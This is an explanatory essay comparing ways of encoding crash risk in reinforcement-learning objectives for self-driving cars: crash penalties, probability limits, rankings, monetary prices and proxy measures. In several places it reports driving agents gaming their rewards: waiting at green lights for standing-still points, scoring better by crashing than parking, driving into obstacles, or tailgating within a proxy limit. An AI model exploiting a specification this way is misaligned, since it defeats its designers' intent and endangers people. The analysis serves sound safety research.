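*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) uses a less extreme way to put arrival first. Its criterion, GUBS, gives priority to trips that reach the goal but doesn't require the agent to maximise the probability of reaching it, because it ranks outcomes instead of policies. Suppose, for illustration, that a trip that arrives scores between 1 and 2, depending on its cost, and a failed trip scores 0. Any arrival then scores higher than any failure. But if arriving with Fast scores 1.6 and arriving with Slow scores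 1.5, their expected scores are 1.5999 and 1.5000, so Fast ranks higher even though it is less safe.

GUBS makes planning more complex because its optimal policies are not Markovian, meaning the best action can depend on more than the current state. In the illustration, the score for a trip that arrives can never fall below 1, so it has to level off as travel time and fuel use rise. Another ten minutes therefore lowers the score less on a trip that has already used a lot of time and fuel, so the agent has to keep track of how much it has used.

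### Counting the cost of failed trips

Averaging over successful trips alone leaves out the time and fuel used on failed ones. The ranking treats two policies as equal if they have the same probability of arriving and the same average travel time and fuel use when they arrive, even if one fails after five minutes and the other after five hours.

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, address this problem with a criterion called min-cost given max-prob. The agent still first maximises the probability of arriving, then minimises the average cost over all trips, counting a failed trip's costs up to the moment when arrival becomes impossible. If every crash under Fast happens after five minutes, the average for Fast is 9.9997, compared with 10.00 for successful trips alone.

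As before, crashing slightly lowers the travel time and fuel counted for a trip, but here the agent cannot exploit this by crashing more often, because it compares only policies with the same probability of arriving. It can still benefit from failing sooner. That seems reasonable for a delivery robot that gets stuck, but less so for a car, because a crash in the first minute is no better than one in the tenth.

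### Minimising cost with a limit on failure

All the ranked methods share one feature, which is that they accept any increase in cost for any improvement in the chance of arriving. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, considers the resulting policies too conservative. Finite penalties avoid that, but Otsubo points out that the relationship between the penalty and the resulting failure probability is unclear. The proposed alternative is to choose the failure probability directly:

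minimise expected cost, subject to P(never arriving) ≤ ε

Otsubo solves this for two averages of combined travel time and fuel. One covers only successful trips, and the other also includes failed trips up to the point of failure. With ε at 1 in 100,000, Middle is the best choice for the invented trip under either average, because Fast fails too often and Slow has a higher combined travel time and fuel. Parked fails on every trip, so the limit excludes it without our having to assign it an infinite travel time or fuel use.

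Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that has to cross a square room with two obstacles. It moves at a constant speed and can turn by up to 60 degrees every tenth of a second, with a random steering error of up to 15 degrees. A collision with an obstacle or a wall ends the run. The robot can pass the first obstacle on the right, which takes longer, or squeeze between the obstacle and the wall on the left.

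These are the results of 100,000 runs for each policy, when the costs cover successful runs only:

| Method | Average cost of successful runs | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability first | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| Failure probability at most 5% | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |

Allowing a 5% chance of failure lowered the objective value by about 17% and raised the number of collisions from 9 to 3,014. Whether the first policy was too conservative depends on what the robot hits. The time saved may well be worth it if the robot bumps into cardboard boxes, but no one would accept that trade-off for a car.

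Including the costs of failed runs made little difference until Otsubo raised the cost that follows a collision with the wall from 1 to 100. The policy that included these costs then went from 250 wall collisions to none, but its collisions with obstacles rose from 2,764 to 3,083. It failed about as often as before because the limit controls the number of failures, while the costs affect which kind occur.

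If some trips are allowed to fail, the car can also lower its average travel time by abandoning slow ones. Suppose 95% of trips take 20 minutes and the other 5%, which meet a traffic jam, take an hour. The average is 22 minutes. If the car abandons its trip whenever it meets a jam, the average over successful trips drops to 20 minutes. Counting ten minutes for each abandoned trip lowers the average further, to 19.5 minutes. A 5% limit on failures would permit this, but with a limit of 1 in 100,000 the car could gain almost nothing by it.

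The best policy within the limit may involve random choice. If ε were 2 in 100,000, randomly using Fast on a third of trips and Middle on the rest would meet the limit exactly, at an average cost of about 10.27, compared with 10.40 for Middle alone. Otsubo likewise obtains optimal policies that choose at random among several fixed ones before the run begins. A passenger might object that the actual risk is twice the stated limit on a third of trips.

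P(never arriving) is hard to measure because no finite observation can confirm that a trip never arrives. Otsubo replaces it with a discounted measure that counts every step on which the agent has not yet arrived. A trip that never arrives counts as 1, and one that arrives after N steps counts as 1 − γᴺ. The measure therefore never underestimates the true probability, and it approaches that probability as γ approaches 1.

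In the robot test γ was 0.999, so a successful run of 16 steps counted as about 0.016 of a failure. That is nearly a third of the 5% allowance, which may partly explain why the robot failed on only 3% of its runs. For a 20-minute drive with 12,000 steps and a failure limit of 1 in 100,000, γ would have to be above 0.999999999 to keep successful trips alone from exceeding the limit. A crash is easier to count than a failure to arrive, because it happens at a definite step.

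### Infinity for a trip or for a policy

A constraint can itself be written with an infinity, as long as it applies to policies and not to trips:

score of a policy = its average travel cost if P(crash) ≤ d, and ∞ otherwise

Minimising this score is exactly the constrained problem. The designer works out the average first and applies the infinity afterwards, so a rare crash cannot swamp all the other trips. With d at 1 in 100,000, the two uses of infinity give very different results:

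| Policy | Infinite cost for every trip that fails | Infinite cost for every policy above the crash limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | ∞ | ∞ |
| Middle | ∞ | 10.40 |
| Slow | ∞ | 13.50 |

If we assign infinity to failed trips, we can only tell the policies apart by comparing their risks first, which again selects Slow no matter how much time and fuel it uses. If we instead assign infinity to policies above the risk limit, Middle and Slow are both eligible, and we choose the one with the lower combined travel time and fuel.

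Parked still needs separate treatment because its crash probability of 0 is within every limit. It has no successful trips, so its average cost over them is undefined. Kolobov and colleagues set this average to 0, which is harmless in their ranking because a policy that never arrives already comes last. In the constrained problem, a cost of 0 would make Parked the best policy.

Giving Parked an infinite score rules it out, but does not rule out a policy that stays parked on 99 trips out of 100 and sets off only when the road is empty. Its rare trips are quick and safe, with an average cost of, say, 9.70, so it would score better than Middle if only successful trips counted. A designer could add a limit on the share of trips that do not arrive, or charge for each cancelled trip. At 30 per cancellation, roughly what a taxi might cost, this policy would average about 29.80, much worse than Middle.

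The same charge can apply to trips that end in a crash, since the crash limit already covers crash risk and the charge only has to account for the missed arrival. The exact charge then matters very little. At 1 crash in 100,000 trips, counting a crashed trip as 2.50, 30 or even 100 changes the average cost of Middle by less than 0.001.

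## Why not put a price on crashes and add them in as well?

The charge for a crashed trip could cover much more than the missed arrival. If it also covered repairs, injuries and deaths, a designer could drop the crash limit and have the agent minimise one total:

total cost = expected travel cost + crash price × P(crash)

On the invented trip, the totals at several crash prices are:

| Crash price | Fast | Middle | Slow | Cheapest |
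|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.04 | 10.41 | 13.50 | Fast |
| 13,000 | 10.52 | 10.53 | 13.53 | Fast |
| 14,000 | 10.56 | 10.54 | 13.53 | Middle |
| 380,000 | 25.20 | 14.20 | 14.26 | Middle |
| 400,000 | 26.00 | 14.40 | 14.30 | Slow |

Middle costs 0.40 more per trip than Fast and prevents 30 crashes per million trips, so it becomes cheaper once the price of a crash exceeds 0.40/0.00003, or about 13,300. Slow becomes the cheapest above 387,500 (rounded earlier to 390,000). The agent drives the same way at every price between these two, although the higher is 29 times the lower. But raising the price from 13,000 to 14,000 switches the agent from Fast to Middle, which cuts the crash probability to a quarter of what it was.

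The jumps are this large because there are only a few policies to choose from. A real agent can pick from countless speeds and following distances, so its crash rate would probably change in many smaller steps as the price rose, but the designer would not have a table showing them.

If the price of a crash is high enough, cancelling the trip gives the lowest total. With a charge of 30 for a cancelled trip, Parked has the lowest total once a crash costs more than 8.25 million. The 2026 truck study uses a price of €1,000 per collision, which excludes the losses of the insurer and the victims. At that price, Fast would have the lowest total here.

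### How published rewards priced a crash

In 2021, Knox and colleagues checked what crashes cost in the reward functions of published research. They collected 19 papers, 13 from leading robotics and machine learning venues and 6 from venues closer to driving, and studied 10 of them closely. This took a lot of correspondence, because only one of the 10 papers described its reward, discounting, time steps and stopping rules in full. These 10 include the nine rewards mentioned earlier, seven of which scored a halfway crash above staying parked. (In the tenth, a crash seems to be impossible.)

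One of the seven rewards, published with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, weighted progress far more heavily than collision damage. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway scored 501 and a parked car scored 0. Another of the seven was for a racing game, so it would not be expected to encourage real-world caution.

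A safe arrival in CARLA scored 1,003, so a reward like this does not encourage crashing. But it causes problems when taking risks saves time or when the car cannot arrive safely.

Two of the nine rewards did put the parked car above the wreck. To measure how much crashing these two would still tolerate, Knox and colleagues looked for the indifference point, which is the mix of arrivals and crashes that scores exactly the same as never moving. If p is the share of arrivals in the mix, then:

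score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One of the two came from a 2018 paper on crossing junctions with a blocked view. It took away 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a crash, and gave 1 point for getting across. A left turn of about 20 metres takes roughly 4 seconds, so it scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. This gives:

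p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

That is about five successful turns for every crash, or one crash per 110 metres. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than refusing to drive.

The stricter of the two rewards, which penalized faster collisions more, had its indifference point at about 1 km per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 km, by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than this driver and still score higher than a parked car.

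The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile, and a trained agent may crash far less often. Suppose that on the invented trip a crash costs 20,000 and a cancellation costs 30. Driving is then better than staying at home as long as the car crashes less than about once in 1,000 trips, or 25,000 km. The best policy at that price is Middle, which crashes once in 2.5 million km. So a very low indifference point shows that the crash price is out of proportion to the other rewards, but it doesn't predict how the car will drive.

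A low crash price can still lead an agent to crash in some situations. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from the audit in which an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but an agent that loses points every second may score higher by driving into it. Under the junction reward, without its time limit, hitting the obstacle would score higher once the wait passed 200 seconds. On the invented trip, waiting costs 0.30 a minute and the crash price is 13,300, so the car would have to wait for a month before hitting the obstacle became cheaper.

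Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards, and all eight had used some form of trial and error. They set weights, trained an agent, looked at how it drove and adjusted the weights. The final crash penalty was therefore whatever made a team's algorithm learn well in its own test, which may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

A reasonable defence of low crash penalties is that heavy ones can teach an untrained agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that the training penalty can start low and rise to the true price as the agent improves.

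### Have rewards improved since?

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite the audit but still set a low crash penalty. Their agent earns 100 points for a complete route. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point, so a crash halfway scores 49, while a car that never moves scores 0. They keep the penalty small so that, early in training, the agent does not lose points for starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route.

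It seems to have worked fairly well. On a CARLA benchmark, the agent's collision figure was 0.36 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians, against 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach, an older agent whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. Some of that gap must come from training on 30 times as much data. But the older reward also gave points for standing still at red lights, and some agents learned to wait at green ones until the next red.

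Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use about the simplest reward possible: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A parked car scores higher than one that crashes, as it should. But a car that crashes as often as it arrives scores the same on average as a parked car, and that crash rate would be unacceptable for a taxi service.

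The trained cars did much better than that, causing a collision in 2.1% of scenarios when tested among recorded human traffic. Adding three hours of human driving data to the training lowered this to 0.6% with the crash penalty still at −1, so the penalty was not the only thing that determined how safely they drove.

Other recent reward functions also penalize crashes lightly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets +100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so one arrival offsets two crashes. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arriving adds 25 points, hitting a vehicle subtracts 10 and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist subtracts 15, so three arrivals offset five collisions with pedestrians. Both reward functions have further terms that would shift these ratios.

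*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) has a neater solution to the problem of crashes that raise the overall score. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, so the car loses any points for progress it made just before the impact.

Abouelazm and colleagues designed their 2025 reward with the audit in mind. The agent loses 25 to 50 points for a crash, depending on speed, and none for running out of time, so it has less reason to force its way through. They also added a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles. With their weights, though, about 63 steps at the desired speed earn enough progress points to offset a crash at that speed. On a long enough route, the halfway crash would again score higher.

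They tested the agent at junctions without traffic lights. The penalty for closeness cut collisions from 35.5% of runs to 19.6% in the lightest traffic, and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. However, cars left the road more often, so part of the gain only replaced one kind of failure with another. In the heaviest traffic, cars left the road in 12.8% of runs, compared with none without the penalty.

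These papers are not a systematic sample. Some of them avoid the audit's worst result, but their penalties are still in points, and nobody can say whether 15 points is too little for hitting a cyclist without knowing what a point is worth. The truck study's penalties are in euros, so readers can at least judge whether they are too low.

### Choosing a crash rate and letting the price follow

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers should stop trying to guess the right penalty, because nobody can check before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. They also argued that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

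OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a blog post about the same work, illustrates this with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable when trips earn enough. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and have the learning algorithm adjust the fine, which is the multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

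This is close to the advice from Knox and colleagues to start with a low penalty and raise it. But they would stop once the penalty reflects the harm a crash does, whatever crash rate results, while Ray and colleagues would stop once the crash rate reaches the chosen level, however high the penalty is by then.

On the invented trip, any price between 13,300 and 387,500 would give a crash rate of 1 in 100,000. We know that range only because the table lists the crash probability of every policy. A designer has to find those probabilities by training and testing, and so would have to start by guessing a price. There are also some crash rates that no fixed price will produce. If the target is 2 in 100,000, the lowest-cost solution is the earlier mixture of one third Fast and two thirds Middle. At a price of 13,333, that mixture costs the same as either policy alone, so the agent has no reason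 to choose it, and at any other price it costs more than one of them.

A limit is also easier to adjust in small steps, as long as the agent may mix policies. If the limit is tightened from 10 to 9 crashes per million trips, the agent uses Slow on one trip in eight, which raises the average travel cost from 10.40 to about 10.79. Without mixing, the same change would rule out Middle and raise the cost to 13.50.

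Newer methods weaken the argument a little. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw a crash penalty at random for each simulated car and include it in what the agent observes. They do this so that some simulated drivers are more careful than others, but a designer could also use a network like this to measure the crash rate at many penalties after a single training run, and then pick a penalty. However, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that the designer then has to search for a good range of penalties to train on.

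The same paper describes a more serious obstacle to finding a fixed relationship between price and crash rate. Cars trained among copies of themselves rarely caused collisions with those copies, but their crash rate did not stay low in traffic that followed a standard model of human driving. This was true for both a simple reward and a more elaborate one. The crash rate therefore depends on the other traffic as well as on the price. A crash limit does not solve this either, since a policy can meet the limit in training and exceed it elsewhere.

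The argument also depends on the designer starting with a crash rate in mind. A designer who starts with an estimate of what a crash costs has the opposite problem, because they can't tell from a limit of 1 in 100,000 how much travel time the agent will give up to prevent a crash.

Ray and colleagues' saturation argument is weak for crashes, because the last crashes prevented would have hurt people as badly as the first. The argument makes more sense for something like the gap between a car and a cyclist. Once the gap is two metres, a third metre probably adds little.

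### The price of a small risk of death

Governments routinely put a price on deaths, for example when they decide whether a safer junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

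That is the current US figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year, from the March 2026 update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets comparable values for preventing injuries, so a crash price can include injuries as well as deaths.

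Knox and colleagues propose a reward measured in money, in which the value of a statistical life would set the price of a death. At the American prices for time and petrol, Middle is the best policy on the invented trip if a crash is priced between about $33,000 and $485,000. If that price covers only deaths, at $14.2 million each, it falls in this range when between one crash in 430 and one in 29 kills someone.

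A wide range like this makes the price a poor tool for hitting an exact crash rate, but it helps a designer who starts with a price, because a rough estimate of the harm is often good enough. Middle would remain the best policy across most of the range even if the value of a statistical life rose by half, as it has since 2012.

Pricing crashes can also show that a trip is not worth the risk. If every crash killed one person, the expected cost of deaths with Slow would be $28.40 per trip. With the travel cost of $14.45, the total would be $42.85, so cancelling for $30 would be better. A limit of 1 crash in 100,000 trips would allow the same trip.

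A price on crashes can also reflect their severity. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with a single collision penalty, a minor bump is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some rewards therefore raise the penalty with speed, though by different amounts. In the stricter of the two rewards that passed the first test in the audit, the penalty for a crash at 20 metres per second is four times the penalty at 10. In the reward that Sisask et al. use, it is only one and a half times as large. A limit on the number of crashes doesn't account for severity unless the designer adds separate limits for different kinds of crash.

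The strongest economic objection to a limit is that it gives the agent no reason to reduce crash risk below the limit. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the agent would choose Middle over Slow even if Slow cost only one cent more. If crashes were instead priced at 100,000 each, preventing 8 per million trips would be worth 0.80 per trip, so the agent would accept any extra travel cost below that.

A limit can also lead the agent to accept very different increases in travel cost for the same reduction in crash risk. Suppose the policy with the lowest travel cost crashes on 30 trips per million on both a country road and a city road, and the limit is 10 per million on each. Meeting the limit adds 0.04 to the travel cost of a trip on the country road and 6.00 on the city road.

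| Road | Extra travel cost per trip | Crashes prevented per million trips | Cost per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.04 | 20 | 2,000 |
| City | 6.00 | 20 | 300,000 |

Suppose the car could prevent another 5 crashes per million trips on the country road at a cost of 10,000 per crash. If the designer tightened the country limit to 5 and loosened the city limit to 15, the total number of crashes would stay the same, given equal traffic. Each country trip would cost 0.05 more and each city trip 1.50 less. Two separate limits rule out this saving. A single crash price would allow it, and so would one limit on the average across both roads, although people in the city would then face three times the risk of those in the country.

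### Putting safety first in a ranking

Some researchers rank the objectives instead of pricing them and adding them up. They put safety at or near the top, just as the methods described earlier put arrival before cost. This is called lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words.

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes a driving agent by Li and Czarnecki with four ranked goals: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Each goal has a threshold, and an action that meets it is then judged on the next goal, so the agent does not have to sacrifice everything else for a tiny improvement in safety.

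Without thresholds, that sacrifice can be very large. A strict ranking by crash probability would choose a policy over Slow even if it took an hour longer and prevented only one more crash in 10 million trips. The extra hour costs 18.00 per trip, so each prevented crash would cost 180 million.

If the ranking puts crash risk first, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and travel cost second, Middle is the best option, as it is under the crash limit. The two methods differ when no option meets the threshold. If a car is already sliding on ice and every action is too dangerous, the limit gives no way to choose among them, but a ranking can still put the least dangerous first.

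The review lists the drawbacks of this approach. The order of goals has to be strict, so two goals cannot be equally important, and someone still has to tune each threshold by hand. The review suggests rulebooks, which need no thresholds, as an alternative. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Developers can write it themselves or learn it partly from data.

The 2025 reward by Abouelazm and colleagues is based on rulebooks but turns the ranking back into a weighted sum. Each level gets a quarter of the weight of the level above, so progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. This makes training easier, but the ranking is no longer strict, because a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of progress. They also moved progress up from the bottom, where rulebooks often place it, because an agent that gives progress the lowest priority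 may learn never to move.

### Who decides what counts as a crash?

All of these methods need a definition of a crash, and the definition may be wrong. Ray and colleagues discuss this as an objection to constraints. The designer has to write a cost function as well as a reward, and a mistake in the cost function can make the agent unsafe. On this view, constraints move the problem of specifying good behaviour without solving it.

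They reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from people, since an agent that can learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function the same way. They also expect that separating what the agent should do from what it must not do will make learning easier, and that the prohibitions will carry over between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people is useful whatever a robot is building. They present these benefits as conjectures, and the last one is not unique to constraints, since a monetary price on crashes could carry over from a car to a van just as well.

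The objection is right that a limit is only as good as its definition of a crash, but the same is true of a price. The cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with three hours of human data were in a collision in 1.6% of the test scenarios and caused a collision in 0.6%. They would exceed a 1% limit if every collision counted, but meet it if only the collisions they caused counted. Jaeger and colleagues report that CARLA treats the agent as at fault even when another car runs a red light and hits it from behind. That seems unfair, but if being hit from behind never counted, a car could brake sharply in front of a close follower without incurring the price or using up any of its limit.

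## How is crash probability written as a constraint, and who sets the limit?

Once the designer has decided which collisions count, it takes only a little algebra to write their probability as a constraint. If c_t is the crash cost from the first section, 1 at the step of a crash and 0 at every other step, the total

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

is 1 on a trip with a crash and 0 on every other trip. Its average is therefore

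E[C] = 1 × P(crash) + 0 × (1 − P(crash)) = P(crash)

The constraint is then E[C] ≤ d.

This works only if the crash ends the trip. If the simulation continues, a car that scrapes along a barrier for three seconds, at ten steps a second, may accumulate a cost of 30. The undiscounted total can then be higher than the crash probability but never lower. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024), episodes continue after a violation. This makes the probability of a violation hard to compute, so the paper uses the expected discounted total instead.

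### What discounting does to the limit

Many algorithms discount crash costs just as they discount rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts about 5% as much as a crash now (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A crash ten minutes ahead counts for practically nothing.

Suppose all 12,000 steps of a 20-minute trip are equally risky. The discount weights add up to about 100, so the discounted total is about 1/120 of the crash probability. A designer who set the limit d at 1 in 100,000 and measured the discounted total from the start of the trip would accept a car that crashes on 1 trip in 830.

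In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) defend discounting. They object to an earlier method that summed undiscounted costs up to a fixed horizon, because an action can lead to a violation after any horizon chosen. This is a fair objection to a short horizon, but a trip ends, so its costs can be summed over the whole trip. Discounting also has an effective horizon, of about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

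This is less of a problem for their method than in the 20-minute example, because the agent estimates the discounted risk again in every state. A crash that counts for 5% when it is 30 seconds away counts for 50% when it is 7 seconds away. By then, though, the car may have few good options left.

### Per trip, per kilometre or per step

The designer also has to choose what the limit applies to, and the table gives six forms. In the table, Q(s, a) is the expected crash cost over the rest of the trip if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

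| Form | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Per trip | E[C] ≤ d | Risky moments, if the rest of the trip is safe enough |
| Per kilometre | E[C] / E[km] ≤ r | More risk on longer trips |
| Per step | P(crash at step t) ≤ q for every t | More risk on slower trips |
| In every reachable state | Q(s, a) ≤ ε wherever the policy can lead | No situation with a high risk, however rare |
| On the chance of a high total | P(C ≥ m) ≤ d | Any total at all, on a share d of trips |
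| On the worst outcomes | Average of C over the worst share α of trips ≤ b | Bad trips, if their average is within b |

A per-trip limit is easy to explain to a passenger, but it allows the same crash probability on a short trip as on a long one. Middle crashes about 0.4 times per million km. At that rate, a 200 km trip has a crash probability of 8 in 100,000, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 100,000. A 2 km trip could have 12 times that crash rate per kilometre and still meet the limit.

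A limit per kilometre removes that problem but rewards detours. Suppose a 25 km trip has a crash probability of 12 in a million, or 0.48 per million km, and the limit is 0.4. Adding a 10 km loop on a very safe motorway, with a crash probability of 1 in a million, lowers the rate to 0.37. The trip now meets the limit, although its total crash probability has risen to about 13 in a million. The loop takes extra time and fuel, so the agent would choose it only if driving more carefully were worse for the combined objective. For a robotaxi that goes straight from one passenger to the next, a designer can also limit the long-run average crash risk per step, which is one of the standard forms of constraint that Ray and colleagues list.

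To get from a trip to a step, we can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the limit is 2 in 100,000 for a 20-minute trip of 12,000 steps, it is enough for each step to have a crash probability of at most

0.00002 / 12,000 ≈ 0.0000000017

or about 1.7 in a billion. With risks this small, the bound is almost exact.

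The per-step limit is much stricter than the per-trip limit it came from, because the agent cannot take more risk at one step by taking less at others. Suppose a left turn across traffic takes four seconds and has a crash probability of 1 in a million. That is 5% of the limit for the whole trip, but the per-step limit allows only 0.07 in a million over the turn's 40 steps. The agent would have to wait for a much bigger gap or find another route. But a 35-minute trip, with 21,000 steps, could reach 3.5 in 100,000 without breaking the limit at any step, even though the per-trip limit is 2 in 100,000.

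### Rare situations

A car can meet a limit on its average crash probability and still be dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose that on 1 trip in 1,000 a child steps out from behind a parked bus, and the car hits the child on 1% of those trips. If the car never crashes otherwise, its crash probability is 1 in 100,000 per trip, and it meets the same limit as Middle.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work at the driverless vehicle company Nuro, propose the uniformly constrained MDP. It limits Q(s, a) for every state and action that the policy can reach. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the car in the example violates the constraint no matter how rarely the child appears, because its crash probability is 1 in 100 once that happens.

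They contrast a limit on Q with a limit on the cost of each state by itself, regardless of what the policy does next. Their example is a narrow corridor where two vehicles have to negotiate who goes first. Entering is riskier than yielding, so a limit on states would forbid it. A limit on Q lets the agent enter if it has learnt to get through safely.

Taken literally, though, the uniform limit is nearly impossible to meet on a public road. Half a second before another driver hits the car, a crash may be certain whatever the car does. Because the car can reach that state, every policy that drives at all breaks the limit for any ε below 1. In training, Zhou and colleagues relax the problem by weighting each state and action by how often the policy visits it, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid.

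Schmidt and colleagues state an even stronger condition, which covers every action in every state, including actions the policy would never choose, such as accelerating into a wall. The training algorithm again applies a weaker test. It compares the average violations per episode with a threshold of 0.001, so in practice the limit is closer to a per-trip limit.

### High totals and worst outcomes

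Charnes and Cooper introduced chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome, in 1959. For the crash cost C defined above, a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on E[C], because C is always 0 or 1 and so P(C ≥ 1) equals E[C].

Limiting the average of C and limiting the probability that C is large can have different effects when C builds up over a trip, for example if it counts the seconds spent too close to the vehicle in front. One policy might spend 10 seconds too close on every trip, and another might spend 1,000 seconds too close on 1 trip in 100 and none on the rest. Both average 10 seconds per trip, but a rule that C may exceed 60 seconds on at most 1 trip in 1,000 excludes the second policy. Under that rule, a total of 61 seconds counts the same as a total of 1,000.

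Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst share α of trips, so it does reflect how bad those trips are. With a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, it is again only the crash probability on another scale. The worst 1% of Middle's trips include all its crashes, so their average cost is 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001.

Suppose instead that C is the damage in money. One policy has 10 crashes per million trips, each causing 10,000 in damage, and another has 1 crash per million trips, causing 100,000. Both policies average 0.10 per trip and 10 over the worst 1% of trips. The averages differ only over a much smaller share, such as the worst millionth of trips, where they are 10,000 and 100,000. Estimating an average over such a small share takes many millions of trips.

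### Stand-ins for a crash

Once the car drives well, crashes are too rare for an algorithm to learn much from them. Under Middle, the car crashes on average once in 100,000 trips of 24 minutes. Even with one-second steps, that is 144 million steps, while the truck agent in the 2026 study trained for one million. If no crashes occur during training, the algorithm has no crash data to show whether its latest change made them more likely.

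Designers therefore often count a more frequent event that tends to come before a crash. A common choice is based on time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Designers might then count every step on which the time to collision falls below 2 seconds.

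Time to collision can be a misleading measure of danger. If a car is 5 metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. But if the lorry brakes hard, the car will probably hit it. A car approaching a stationary queue at 10 metres per second with 19 metres left has a time to collision of only 1.9 seconds, but it can stop with firm, ordinary braking.

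*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) limits a total that combines a simulated car's actual collisions with four stand-ins: unexpected decisions, predicted collisions, predicted failures to merge before the ramp ends, and an occupied target lane. The lane counts as occupied when another vehicle is within 5 metres of the car along the road and their speeds differ by at most 1.5 metres per second, which must happen often in dense traffic without any crash. A limit of 0.06 on this total therefore does not mean that the car may crash on 6% of merges, and the crash probability cannot be worked out from it.

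A stand-in that predicts crashes well for human drivers may also stop doing so once an agent trains against it. The agent minimizes travel time and fuel within the limit, so if the limit covers only time to collision, it can save time by tailgating without breaking the limit. Similarly, the penalty for closeness described earlier reduced collisions, but more cars left the road. Using several stand-ins together makes such loopholes harder to exploit, but the designer still has to count actual crashes in a simulator afterwards.

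### When every crash counts as 1

A limit on the number of crashes ignores their severity. If a collision has become unavoidable, C will be 1 however fast the car is going, so the agent gains nothing by braking.

A limit on crash probability counts minor and severe crashes equally, but draft UN rules also address severity. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement that when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". A designer can get this behaviour by making the cost C rise with impact speed, but then E[C] is no longer a probability.

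Real-world crash counts include events of very different severity. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Its published rates work out to roughly 180 crashes with any injury over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 3 of which caused serious injury or death.

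A designer could set separate limits, allowing 10 crashes of any kind per million trips but only 1 with a serious injury. Another option is to limit a single weighted total in which a scrape counts as 1 and a serious injury as, say, 100. The weights set how much worse one kind of crash is than another, without setting what a crash is worth in minutes or fuel. People who dislike putting a price on injuries may find that easier to accept, although choosing the 100 is hardly easier than choosing a price.

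### Limits chosen by researchers and riders

In research, the designer usually chooses the limit d. Ray and colleagues describe it as a setting that a human selects. Schmidt and colleagues use 0.001 for their own method and 0.01 for one of the methods they compare it with. Each episode is a single manoeuvre or short drive, such as a merge, a left turn or a roundabout. If a trip contained ten of these, a limit of 0.001 on each would allow a violation on about 1 trip in 100. That may be a sensible target for comparing algorithms, but passengers would not accept it in a taxi.

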